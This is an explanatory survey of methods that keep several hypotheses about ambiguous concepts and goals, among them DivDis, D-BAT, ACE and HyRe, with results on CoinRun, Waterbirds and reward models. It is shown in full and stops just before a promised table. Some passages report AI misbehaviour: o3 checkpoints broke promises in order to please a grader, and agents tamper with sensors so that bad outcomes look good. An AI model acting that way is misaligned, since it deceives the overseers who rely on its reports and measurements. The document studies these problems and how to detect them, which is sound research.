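# Whether methods that track ambiguity in goals and concepts scale to the world models of capable agents

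## What does it mean to track ambiguity in a concept or a goal?

Machine-learning systems learn concepts and goals from examples, and a set of examples often fits more than one concept or goal. Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on photographs of cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. A classifier that responds to the animal gets every photograph right, and so does one that responds only to the background and outputs "cow" for anything on grass. More photographs of the same kind would not show which classifier the engineer wanted, but a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would, because the two classifiers label it differently.

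*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to motivate a method that keeps both classifiers until that photograph arrives. It also cites a case that arose by accident in medical data. In one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a thin chest drain, so a standard classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on untreated patients, the ones for whom a diagnosis is useful.

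A *hypothesis* is one candidate reading of a label, concept or reward that fits the training data. For example, the same label might mean "animal" or "background". A *split* is a distinction between two features that coincided in training but may not coincide later. Tracking ambiguity means keeping several hypotheses, and a record of where they disagree, until something shows which one people meant. Lee and colleagues define the hypotheses that fit as the set of all functions whose average error on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. Any two functions in this set give nearly identical answers on data like the training data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

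Goals can be ambiguous in the same way, and a wrong guess about a goal does more harm because the system acts on it. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns its reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The reward was correct throughout, and the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition from reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, to any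 learning system.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the agent has made a mistake. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which can't be determined from the training data.

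One remedy is better training data. When the same researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents generalised far better. But this requires someone to know in advance how the two goals could diverge and to create training cases where they do, which is sometimes hard. For example, a language model in reinforcement learning gets its reward from a grader, often an automated one. "Do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader will approve" earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two goals by changing what the model believed. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents about the grader's preferences. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise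 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a released product. But they suggest that a model can come to favour the grader's preferences over the developers' intentions during a training run in which the reward never distinguishes between them.

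Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem in general form. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals when exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. They prove that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the goals diverge badly under other conditions and the training method has no bias among agents that are equally capable in training. Real training methods, however, are biased towards whatever is easiest to learn, which in CoinRun was running right.

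### A world model with the reward inside it

The cow classifier's ambiguity becomes apparent when the world changes, but an agent that keeps learning can also run into ambiguity by changing how it describes the world. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, writes a *world model* as a pair M = (F, Q). F is the set of features the agent uses to describe its surroundings, and Q is a probability distribution over those features that represents the agent's beliefs about how they relate. The reward R is also a feature in F, but it is assigned by people, while the agent creates and revises the others.

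Armstrong's example is an agent whose job is to make people happy. After each interaction, the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". F starts with three features: the click, the agent's policy, and the reward. In the training data, the reward is 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one, so the reward and the click carry the same information.

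Now the agent adds a feature for the person's mood at the start. Its predictions of clicks improve, since people in a good mood click "happy" more often, but it gains no reason to doubt that the click is what earns the reward. Then it adds a feature for whether the person smiles, and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly in the old data. The *rewarded feature* has now splintered, meaning the reward might depend on the click, on the smile, or on some mixture. This ambiguity makes no practical difference yet, because on everything the agent has seen, a policy that produces more of one produces more of the other.

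The *reward itself* splinters when the agent meets cases where smiles and clicks on "happy" don't occur together. For example, a smiling person might leave before filling in the survey, or a bored person might click at random and hit "happy". "Maximise clicks" and "maximise smiles" then recommend different behaviour, and the training data support both.

This is an instance of *model splintering*, the breakdown of features or concepts when an agent moves from one world model to another. It happens to people too. For example, "total rest mass" is a simple concept in Newtonian mechanics but not in special relativity. *Concept extrapolation* deals with this breakdown by extending a concept from the situations where an agent learned it to ones where its defining features no longer occur together.

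An agent can also cause the split through its own actions. For example, an agent might be rewarded for enforcing the law, which is fixed during training. If the agent later becomes powerful enough to influence the law, "enforce the law as it stood" and "make law and conduct agree" become different goals. But learning can also bring goals together. An agent rewarded separately for making people happy and for enforcing the law might form a broader feature, such as its programmers' approval, that covers both and offers a way to settle conflicts between them.

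Armstrong also proposes a measure of how far a reward has splintered. Give each candidate reward function r a weight f(r), which is higher the better r matches the training data and the simpler it is to express. Let m(r) be the most of r that the agent could expect to obtain if it pursued r alone. The measure is

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r),

where both sums run over the candidates. The first term is what the agent could get by serving each candidate separately, and the second is what it can get with a single policy for the weighted mixture. Suppose clicks and smiles each have weight one half and a maximum of 1. If one policy secures both, the measure is 1 − 1 = 0, and the ambiguity is harmless. If every policy must give up one entirely to get the other, the mixture yields at most one half, and the measure is one half. With two candidates this is easy to compute. The sums, however, run over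 every reward function that remains plausible.

### Finding hypotheses, then choosing

Lee and colleagues divide the work into two stages. The *diversify stage* trains several hypotheses that all fit the labelled data but differ elsewhere. It finds where they differ by using *unlabelled target data*, which are examples from the new situation that nobody has labelled, such as photographs of cows in the desert without the label "cow". Hypotheses that agree on all of these examples count as one, which leaves fewer to consider. The *disambiguate stage* then uses extra information to choose among the hypotheses. The simplest way is to ask a person to label the examples on which the hypotheses disagree most.

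When no answer is available, the agent can cautiously choose actions that score acceptably under all or most of the remaining hypotheses.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested both routes on the coin game. Their algorithm, ACE, used 50 unlabelled levels with the coin in random places to produce two candidate rewards, which corresponded to "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person could pick the right one after seeing a typical image for each, giving a single bit of feedback. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards, without feedback, got it in 65.42%. A standard agent got it in 59.13%, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy of always heading right. Representing the ambiguity therefore helped even when it was left unresolved. The result comes from one game with one split,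 and ACE is proprietary.

### Why an ordinary ensemble is not enough

Ordinary training returns one hypothesis, and which one depends on the method's biases and on chance. Machine-learning engineers routinely build an ensemble by training the same network, say, ten times from different random starting points and combining the outputs. But all ten runs share the same biases, so they may not produce ten different hypotheses.

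In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained ensembles of networks on data with one simple feature, which was uninformative for half the examples, and many complicated features that predicted the label perfectly. A classifier that uses only the simple feature gets the informative half right and guesses on the rest, for 75% accuracy. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75%, because every member had learned the simple feature and misclassified the same examples. When the researchers made all the features equally simple, different networks learned different ones, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%. Random variation produces different hypotheses only when they are about equally easy to learn, so it does not find the intended hypothesis when that one is harder, as it often is. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021)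 reports that changing the architecture, training settings or random seed had no effect on the bias.

Results are more mixed for large pretrained models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. They pretrained five networks that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each five times per task. The 25 models for each task had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Yet on two of the three tasks, when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining were much more alike, and each tended to overrate the answers that the others preferred. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) offers a reason: networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same region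 of parameter space. This is a problem because pretraining is expensive and most practitioners start from a single pretrained model.

Even in the more varied ensembles, members shared some errors. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and no ensemble prevented this because all the members gave those formats high scores. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a question is settled. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested ensembles that answer only when every member agrees, and some of their unanimous answers on X-ray images were consistently wrong. Using models from different developers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma judge and a larger Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen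 judges of different sizes.

If several distinct hypotheses are wanted, then, the training objective has to ask for them, by rewarding disagreement on the unlabelled target data.

### What it would take to scale

Cows and coins each involve one split and two hypotheses. For ambiguity tracking to *scale* to a capable agent, it has to pass three tests:

- The set of hypotheses must stay manageable, in the time and memory needed to train, store and compare them.
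- Its members must include the distinctions people care about. The click data also fit "reward happy clicks, except from one particular person who has not turned up yet", and a set full of such oddities is no use.
- The agent must still be able to act. If every available action looks bad under some surviving hypothesis, a cautious agent does nothing, and one that asks about each disagreement never stops asking.

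Any one of these tests is easy to pass alone. A method that keeps only two hypotheses has a small set that is simple to act on, but it may leave out the one that matters. It could avoid that risk by keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, but the set would then be large and hard to act on.

A capable agent's world model makes all three harder, partly because of the concepts themselves. People use the word "happiness" to cover smiles, self-reports, certain brain chemicals and a sense of well-being. These usually go together in everyday life, but a person with paralysed facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a program can print "I am happy" forever. An agent with a detailed model of the world has a separate feature for each of these, and any two of them could diverge.

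Other strands never varied in training. Every person in the data, happy or sad, was a biological human, so the labels don't determine whether a cheerful humanoid robot should count as a happy person. The designers didn't think to include an example because the answer would seem obvious to them.

A goal can also depend on features that people cannot see. Friedl and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that an agent able to perform optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned how that environment works, including its causes. Such an agent will have features for hidden causes as well as surface appearances. They describe a drone that steers by camera and laser scanner and streams both feeds to its operator. The operator cannot interpret the laser data, but the drone can infer the shapes and distances of objects from it. An engineer could resolve the ambiguity in the cow example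 by looking at one photograph, but if two hypotheses about the drone's goal differ only in what they imply about the laser readings, someone first has to translate the difference into terms the operator understands.

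## How do the methods find several hypotheses, and what have they achieved?

A training procedure that rewards hypotheses for differing needs a definition of difference. DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), by Lee and colleagues, pushes hypotheses towards statistically independent predictions. D-BAT pushes each new hypothesis to contradict the earlier ones. The method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* pushes hypotheses to respond to different features of the input.

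### DivDis: several heads on one network

A DivDis network has a shared *backbone*, which computes features of the input, and several *heads*, small output layers that each turn those features into a prediction. Each head represents one hypothesis. At every training step the network processes a batch of labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled target data, and the optimiser lowers the sum

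Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ K(fᵢ).

The first and last sums run over the heads fᵢ, and the middle one over pairs of heads. The engineer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

L is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled batch. It keeps every head among the hypotheses that fit the training data.

I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled batch, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. Formally, it measures how far the joint distribution of the two predictions is from the product of their separate distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels on grass and sand, with all four combinations equally common. If both heads classify by background, they always agree, and I = log 2 ≈ 0.69. If one classifies by animal and the other by background, all four pairs of predictions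 are equally common, so the predictions are independent and I = 0. The optimiser can therefore lower the sum by turning one head into an animal classifier. Two heads that always disagree would also give I ≈ 0.69, so inverting one head's predictions would not lower I.

However, a head can bring I down to zero just by outputting "cow" for every unlabelled photograph, because a constant output carries no information about the other heads' outputs. The third term, K, discourages this. It is the KL divergence between the mix of labels a head gives on the unlabelled batch and a mix the engineer expects, such as the proportions in the training data. K is optional, and DivDis often works nearly as well without it.

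On a toy problem with points in a plane, both heads first learned the same rule. They diverged only after about 100 iterations, once both fitted the labels. A DivDis training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, mainly because the network processes two batches instead of one.

To choose among the heads, Lee and colleagues mostly use *active querying*. For each unlabelled example they add up the differences between the heads' predictions. A person labels the few examples with the largest totals, and the head that gets most of them right wins. Most of their experiments used 16 labels. Labelling a random sample instead has the advantage that people can do it before training, but it spends labels on examples where the heads already agree. For random labels, Lee and colleagues prove that

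m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. With two heads, a gap of one half and a 5% chance of failure, m is about 35. The number of labels grows slowly with the number of heads, but quickly as the best two become more alike.

A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels. Heat maps can show which part of a training image each head responded to, and someone who knows which part matters can pick the head that uses it.

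### D-BAT: one model at a time

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first network, h₁, learns in the ordinary way. The second, h₂, minimises its loss on the labelled data plus a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on each unlabelled example:

A = −log( p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ assigns to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If both assign "cow" a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If h₂ assigns "cow" only 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. A third network pays the penalty for agreeing with either of the first two.

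The penalty comes from a worst-case argument. Without labels for the target data, nobody can measure h₁'s error there. Suppose some hypothesis is right on both the training data and the target data. It is then one of the hypotheses that fit the training data, so on the target data, h₁'s error is at most its largest disagreement with any of them. Training h₂ to disagree with h₁ as much as possible approximates that worst case, and so estimates how wrong h₁ could be.

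Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both networks together. This was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complicated hypotheses and lose the simplest one. The simplest hypothesis is sometimes the right one, so they preferred to train h₁ alone first and keep it.

There is also a proof that the method works in an idealised case. Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, h₁ uses colour, and the unlabelled data consist of the combinations of colour and shape that never occurred in training. Then the best h₂ uses shape alone. The proof depends on the unlabelled data containing those new combinations. If every unlabelled cow also stood on grass, neither D-BAT nor DivDis would have examples that distinguish "animal" from "background".

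The method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* uses no target data. It passes the training data through a fixed, pretrained encoder and trains many classifiers on the resulting features. A classifier's gradient shows which features its output is most sensitive to, and the method penalises pairs of classifiers whose gradients point the same way. However, Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the classifiers can't use any feature that the encoder has discarded. The method also needs many classifiers, up to 96 in its original experiments, and it failed when Lee and colleagues made the classifiers share parameters to save computation.

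### Results on images and text

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training but not in the new situation. The hardest tests have *complete correlation*, meaning the spurious feature predicts every training label. Waterbirds is a standard benchmark made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. Normally, the bird and background don't match in 240 of its 4,795 training images. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 and trained DivDis with two heads, using unlabelled images with birds and backgrounds freely mixed.

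*Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, such as water birds on land. DivDis reached 82.4% on this measure, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, which is worse than guessing. Using labels to pick the better member of the ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds. Choosing between hypotheses therefore helped little when training had not produced a good one. The ensemble had no access to the unlabelled images that DivDis used, so the gap reflects the effect of those images as well as the training objective.

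The same pattern held on other data with complete correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Intended feature and spurious feature | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird; background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Whether one contradicts the other; words such as "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Four pairs, such as heavy make-up; big lips | 23.0–71.9% | 67.1–85.6% |

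DivDis did not win everywhere. On one of the CelebA pairs, wavy hair and high cheekbones, it scored 67.1%, below ordinary training at 71.9%.

In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. The digit is much easier to learn, so existing methods ignored the vehicle and scored about 50% when the two no longer matched. DivDis scored over 75%, and one actively chosen label was enough to identify the better head. As Lee and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the training data, ordinary training caught up with DivDis.

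In these tests the researchers had created the split. Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, is closer to ordinary use because the differences between its images come from the hospitals that produced them. DivDis used about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones, and reached 90.4% accuracy on a hospital absent from the labelled data. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7%.

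The gain was smaller on the chest X-rays where a classifier can detect the drain used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapsed lung itself. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. This figure rose from 0.717 under ordinary training to 0.737 for patients with no drain, and barely changed for patients with one, from 0.904 to 0.902. So the chosen head relied somewhat more on the lung, but the classifier still performed much worse on untreated patients.

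DivDis's weakest result came from the standard version of CelebA, where the label is hair colour, the spurious feature is gender, and the training data contain some exceptions to the link between them. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. JTT, which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong, reached 81.1%. But JTT needed examples with known subgroups to tune its settings. When the researchers tuned it on average accuracy alone, it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. A method that learns from exceptions can therefore be the better choice when the training data contain them and someone has labelled the subgroups.

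D-BAT's results also varied with the data. On digits whose colour matched their label in training, the better of its two networks reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training. On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, accuracy went from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the noise.

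### ACE and the coin

Armstrong and colleagues' work on CoinRun applied diversification to goals instead of labels. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply it to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), belonged to the company Aligned AI, and the 2023 paper describes its inputs and outputs but not its method.

The researchers first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right. The agent then explored the 50 unlabelled levels, moving mostly to the right, while they recorded the first 50 time steps of each. Each data point combined the last two screen images with a bar showing the agent's action. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

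A person gave the single bit of feedback by picking the coin reward. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using that reward in place of the real one. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 further levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Cautious ACE agent, averaging both rewards | 65.42% |
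| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The baseline matters because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent beat the baseline by 3.63 percentage points and the ACE agent by 16.20. In one recorded level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved and suggest that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation, but their experiment supports a smaller claim. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and it is unclear how many of those misses were failures of skill, because there was no comparison agent trained on the true reward in the same levels. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had extra practice on the new levels. Most importantly, the task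 required only two hypotheses, and the difference between them was visible in a pair of pictures.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a mentor for help during play. Their performance improved consistently when they asked for help. But there were also signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin, presumably because running right had always been enough in training. If so, reweighting the agent's own features could not have produced the hypothesis "get the coin". ACE could find it because it worked from the screen images.

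Another approach is to change training so that the agent is less likely to learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one is to maximise average reward over the training levels, so an agent can score almost perfectly while failing on the rare levels where the intended and wrong goals differ. The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst *regret* on any level, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when an agent approximately achieves the first objective, but not when it approximately achieves the second. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. With this approach, the agent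 doesn't keep a list of hypotheses or ask questions, but the training environment must be able to generate levels where the goals differ.

### A published version of ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) made ACE's training loss public in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, where they also described a weakness in the two earlier objectives. The weakness concerns the *spurious ratio*, the share of examples on which the spurious hypothesis and the true one give the same answer. Suppose 90% of the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. The spurious ratio is then 0.9, and a correct pair of hypotheses should disagree on 10% of the photographs. But D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the networks disagree on all of them, and DivDis's is lowest when their predictions are independent, which means disagreeing on half if both labels are equally common.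 Daniels and colleagues prove that the true pair of concepts minimises D-BAT's penalty only at a spurious ratio of 0, and DivDis's only at the ratio that independent predictions would produce. That may help to explain DivDis's low score on standard CelebA, where blond men are rare and hair colour is far from independent of gender.

ACE instead asks the engineer for a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the hypotheses should differ. It then works through each batch as follows:

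1. For each way in which two heads can disagree, such as "cow" from the first and "camel" from the second, it ranks the examples by how probable the heads make that pair of answers.
2. It takes the top examples from each ranking, up to the minimum share.
3. It trains the heads as if those pairs of answers were correct, and leaves the other examples alone.

The minimum share starts at zero and rises during training. The true pair of concepts minimises this loss if the two concepts differ on at least the minimum share of examples. Other pairs may minimise it too, so training may not find the true pair.

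Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, varying the spurious ratio, and ACE matched or outperformed DivDis and D-BAT overall. They also ran the standard Waterbirds benchmark, which includes 240 exceptions to the correlation. With a minimum share of 0.5, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. ACE had a larger advantage over DivDis in recovering the other hypothesis. Its second head identified the background with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis's second head. Recovering both hypotheses matters if nobody knows in advance which one is intended.

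These results also depend heavily on tuning. With a minimum share of 0.1, ACE's worst-group accuracy fell to 53.9%. DivDis's 67.7% is well below the 81.0% or more that Lee and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. Daniels and colleagues tuned all the methods without target labels, as an engineer facing a new situation would have to. They suggest choosing the minimum share by raising it until the loss on held-out data climbs sharply, but they used knowledge of the right answers to decide how sharp the climb must be.

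ACE was also applied to *measurement tampering*, a problem closer to the supervision of capable agents, in which an agent makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the sensors that people rely on. For example, a diamond might be stolen from a vault while the cameras still show it in place. The training data come from cases without tampering, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that the diamond is there" always match. In the unlabelled data, about 10% of the apparently good outcomes are the result of tampering.

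In these datasets the agent never tampers when the outcome is really good, so the two hypotheses can differ only when the sensors show a good outcome but the real outcome is bad. The designers can therefore settle in advance, without labels, which head will learn the intended hypothesis. ACE trains that head to answer "bad" wherever the hypotheses differ.

With small language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, ACE detected fakes better than DivDis on both datasets, and by a wider margin on the second, a set of generated stories. An existing method that looks for contradictions between sensors did best on both datasets, though ACE came within 1% of it on the vault data. Because ACE, unlike that method, doesn't depend on the agent sometimes tampering with one sensor and missing another, it might still work against an agent that always tampers with every sensor.

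### Other methods since 2024

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled examples from the new situation, which are often unavailable until the system is in use. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to work without a separate set of such examples.

Some newer work trains a single robust classifier instead of keeping several hypotheses. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains a classifier to do as well as possible in the worst case over a set of plausible target distributions. With very little unlabelled target data, it improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits. A single classifier is simpler to deploy than a set of hypotheses. But this method favours features that stay predictive across the whole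 set of distributions, and when two features are both predictive and people meant only one of them, someone still has to specify which.

Choosing which examples to have labeled is also difficult. A common strategy in active learning is to pick those about which the classifier is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that a classifier trained on spuriously correlated data is confidently wrong across large regions. For example, a classifier that relies on the background confidently mislabels a cow in the desert, so this strategy doesn't select that image. DivDis avoids this problem by comparing two hypotheses, each of which may be confident. The 2026 paper instead uses metadata, such as the source of each example, as a noisy sign of which examples come from different subpopulations.

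Lee and Finn, two of DivDis's three authors, returned to the disambiguate stage with HyRe, a method introduced in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). The paper attached 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which added only 0.03% to the model's size. To keep the heads from becoming identical, HyRe adds the output of a different fixed, random network to each head's prediction, rather than using a term that rewards disagreement. For a new user or task, HyRe weights each head in proportion to exp(−E), where E is the number of labelled examples the head gets wrong. Each mistake therefore cuts a head's weight by a factor of about 2.7, and no head is ruled out completely.

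HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 sets of preferences. The gain was smaller on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where the original model scored 88.4% and the 100 heads with equal weights scored 87.1%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one labelled example per task category, 88.5% with five, and 89.7% with ten. Weights chosen using the test answers scored 93.1%, so the heads included useful alternatives that HyRe could not identify from ten examples per category.

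HyRe can only reweight the hypotheses it already has. Adapting it to a harmlessness dataset raised accuracy from 50.90% to 57.66%, while a model fine-tuned directly on that kind of data reached 73.30%. On four datasets where the inputs themselves had changed, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, HyRe did no better than weighting the hypotheses equally. The researchers suspect that no combination of the 100 heads captured the behaviour those datasets required.

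## How many hypotheses fit the same data, and can training more of them cover the set?

Most of the experiments so far involved two hypotheses, one based on the intended feature and one on a spurious feature. But many features can coincide in training data, and a learner can combine them in many ways.

### Counting the hypotheses

Suppose each example has a yes/no label and n yes/no features, all of which match the label in training. For the photographs of cows and camels, n is 2, and the features are "the animal is a cow" and "the background is grass".

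The number of rules that fit depends on which rules the learner can express. If a rule can use only one feature, n rules fit. If it can require several features at once, such as "a cow, and on grass", 2^n − 1 rules fit, one for each non-empty set of features. If it can be any function of the features, 2^(2^n − 2) rules fit, because the features have 2^n possible combinations, training fixes the label of only two, and a rule can give either label to each of the others.

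For n = 2, that is four rules. All four accept a cow on grass and reject a camel on sand. Of the other two combinations, "cow" accepts only the cow on sand, "grass" accepts only the camel on grass, "cow and grass" accepts neither, and "cow or grass" accepts both.

| Features that coincide | Single-feature rules | Rules that require one or more features | All functions of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
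| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | about 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | about 4.5 × 10^307 |

The training data are the same across each row, so the difference comes entirely from the language in which the learner writes its hypotheses. This language affects how many labels are needed to identify the right hypothesis, because a yes/no label can at best halve the set of remaining hypotheses. With ten features, four well-chosen labels can identify a single-feature rule, and ten can identify a rule that requires several features. Identifying an arbitrary function takes 1,022 labels, one for each combination missing from training, because the label of one combination gives no information about the others.

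A richer world model raises all these counts. Armstrong's survey agent added a feature for smiles, which matched clicks almost perfectly in its old data. Each such feature adds one single-feature rule, roughly doubles the number of rules that require several features, and raises the number of arbitrary functions to four times its square.

### Diverse hypotheses can all be wrong

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this count ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). A learner that can represent any labelling has q^N ways to label N new examples with q possible classes. Large neural networks come close to this. Office-Home, the set of pictures of everyday objects, has 65 classes, so 100 new pictures allow about 10^181 labellings.

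If we compare hypotheses only by their predictions on unlabelled target data, the set is finite. But with q possible labels and N examples, it can still have q^N members, far too many to train one by one.

Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone can't guarantee that any hypothesis in a set is close to the truth. Their Proposition 2 shows that, for N new examples with two possible labels, there is a set of 2N − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the examples and none is right on more than half. Even the best hypothesis in this set does no better than guessing. Yet the set is as diverse as DivDis or D-BAT could require, because DivDis aims for agreement on half the examples and a pair of D-BAT networks aims for none.

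For example, there are eight ways to label four new photographs that use "cow" an even number of times. Any two of these labellings differ on at least two photographs, because changing a single label would make the number of "cow" labels odd. If the true labelling is one of the eight, each of the other seven (2 × 4 − 1) is therefore wrong on at least two of the four photographs. If the true labelling uses "cow" an odd number of times, the same argument applies to the eight odd labellings.

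The general proof uses a Hadamard code, an error-correcting code made up of 2N strings of N bits, with every pair differing in at least half the positions. The proof picks any one string and flips, in every string, the positions where the chosen one differs from the true labelling. This turns the chosen string into the truth and leaves the distances between strings unchanged. The other 2N − 1 strings are the hypotheses. The proposition omits the condition that a code of this size must exist for the given N. One exists for every power of two, for example, but not for N = 3. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for more than two classes. If q is a prime number and N is a power of q, there are qN − 1 diverse hypotheses, each right on at most 1/q of the examples.

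Random labellings would do slightly better than this set. The best of 1,999 random labellings of 1,000 examples would typically label about 55% of them correctly.

Proposition 2 proves that a useless diverse set exists, but it doesn't prove that training would find one. A network that learns by gradient descent reaches some labellings much more easily than others. Benoit and colleagues therefore conclude that diversification works only if the learner also has a bias towards hypotheses that generalise to the new situation.

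### Does a preference for simplicity solve the problem?

The obvious candidate for such a bias is simplicity. One common scheme gives a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe a weight of 2^−L, so contrived hypotheses get little weight. For example, specifying the exception in "reward happy clicks, except from one particular person" means identifying one person among about eight billion, which takes about 33 extra bits. The hypothesis therefore gets about one eight-billionth of the weight of "reward happy clicks".

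Armstrong makes a similar argument about rewards. Suppose an agent learns its reward from videos of happy people. Many rewards fit the videos, but he expects the simplest ones to fall into two rough families, those defined over the video feed and those defined over the people filmed. If so, an agent might need only one candidate from each family.

This works only if training favours simple hypotheses, the intended hypothesis is among the simplest, and the number of families stays small.

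There is good evidence that training systematically favours some hypotheses over others. Benoit and colleagues measured this with an *agreement score*. They trained two networks on the same labelling from different random starting points and recorded how often the two agreed on unseen images. A high score means the labelling follows a pattern that this kind of network learns consistently. The table compares random labels, the true labels, and the labellings that D-BAT and DivDis found starting from untrained networks. The CIFAR-10 task was to separate small photographs of everyday objects and animals into two groups of five categories.

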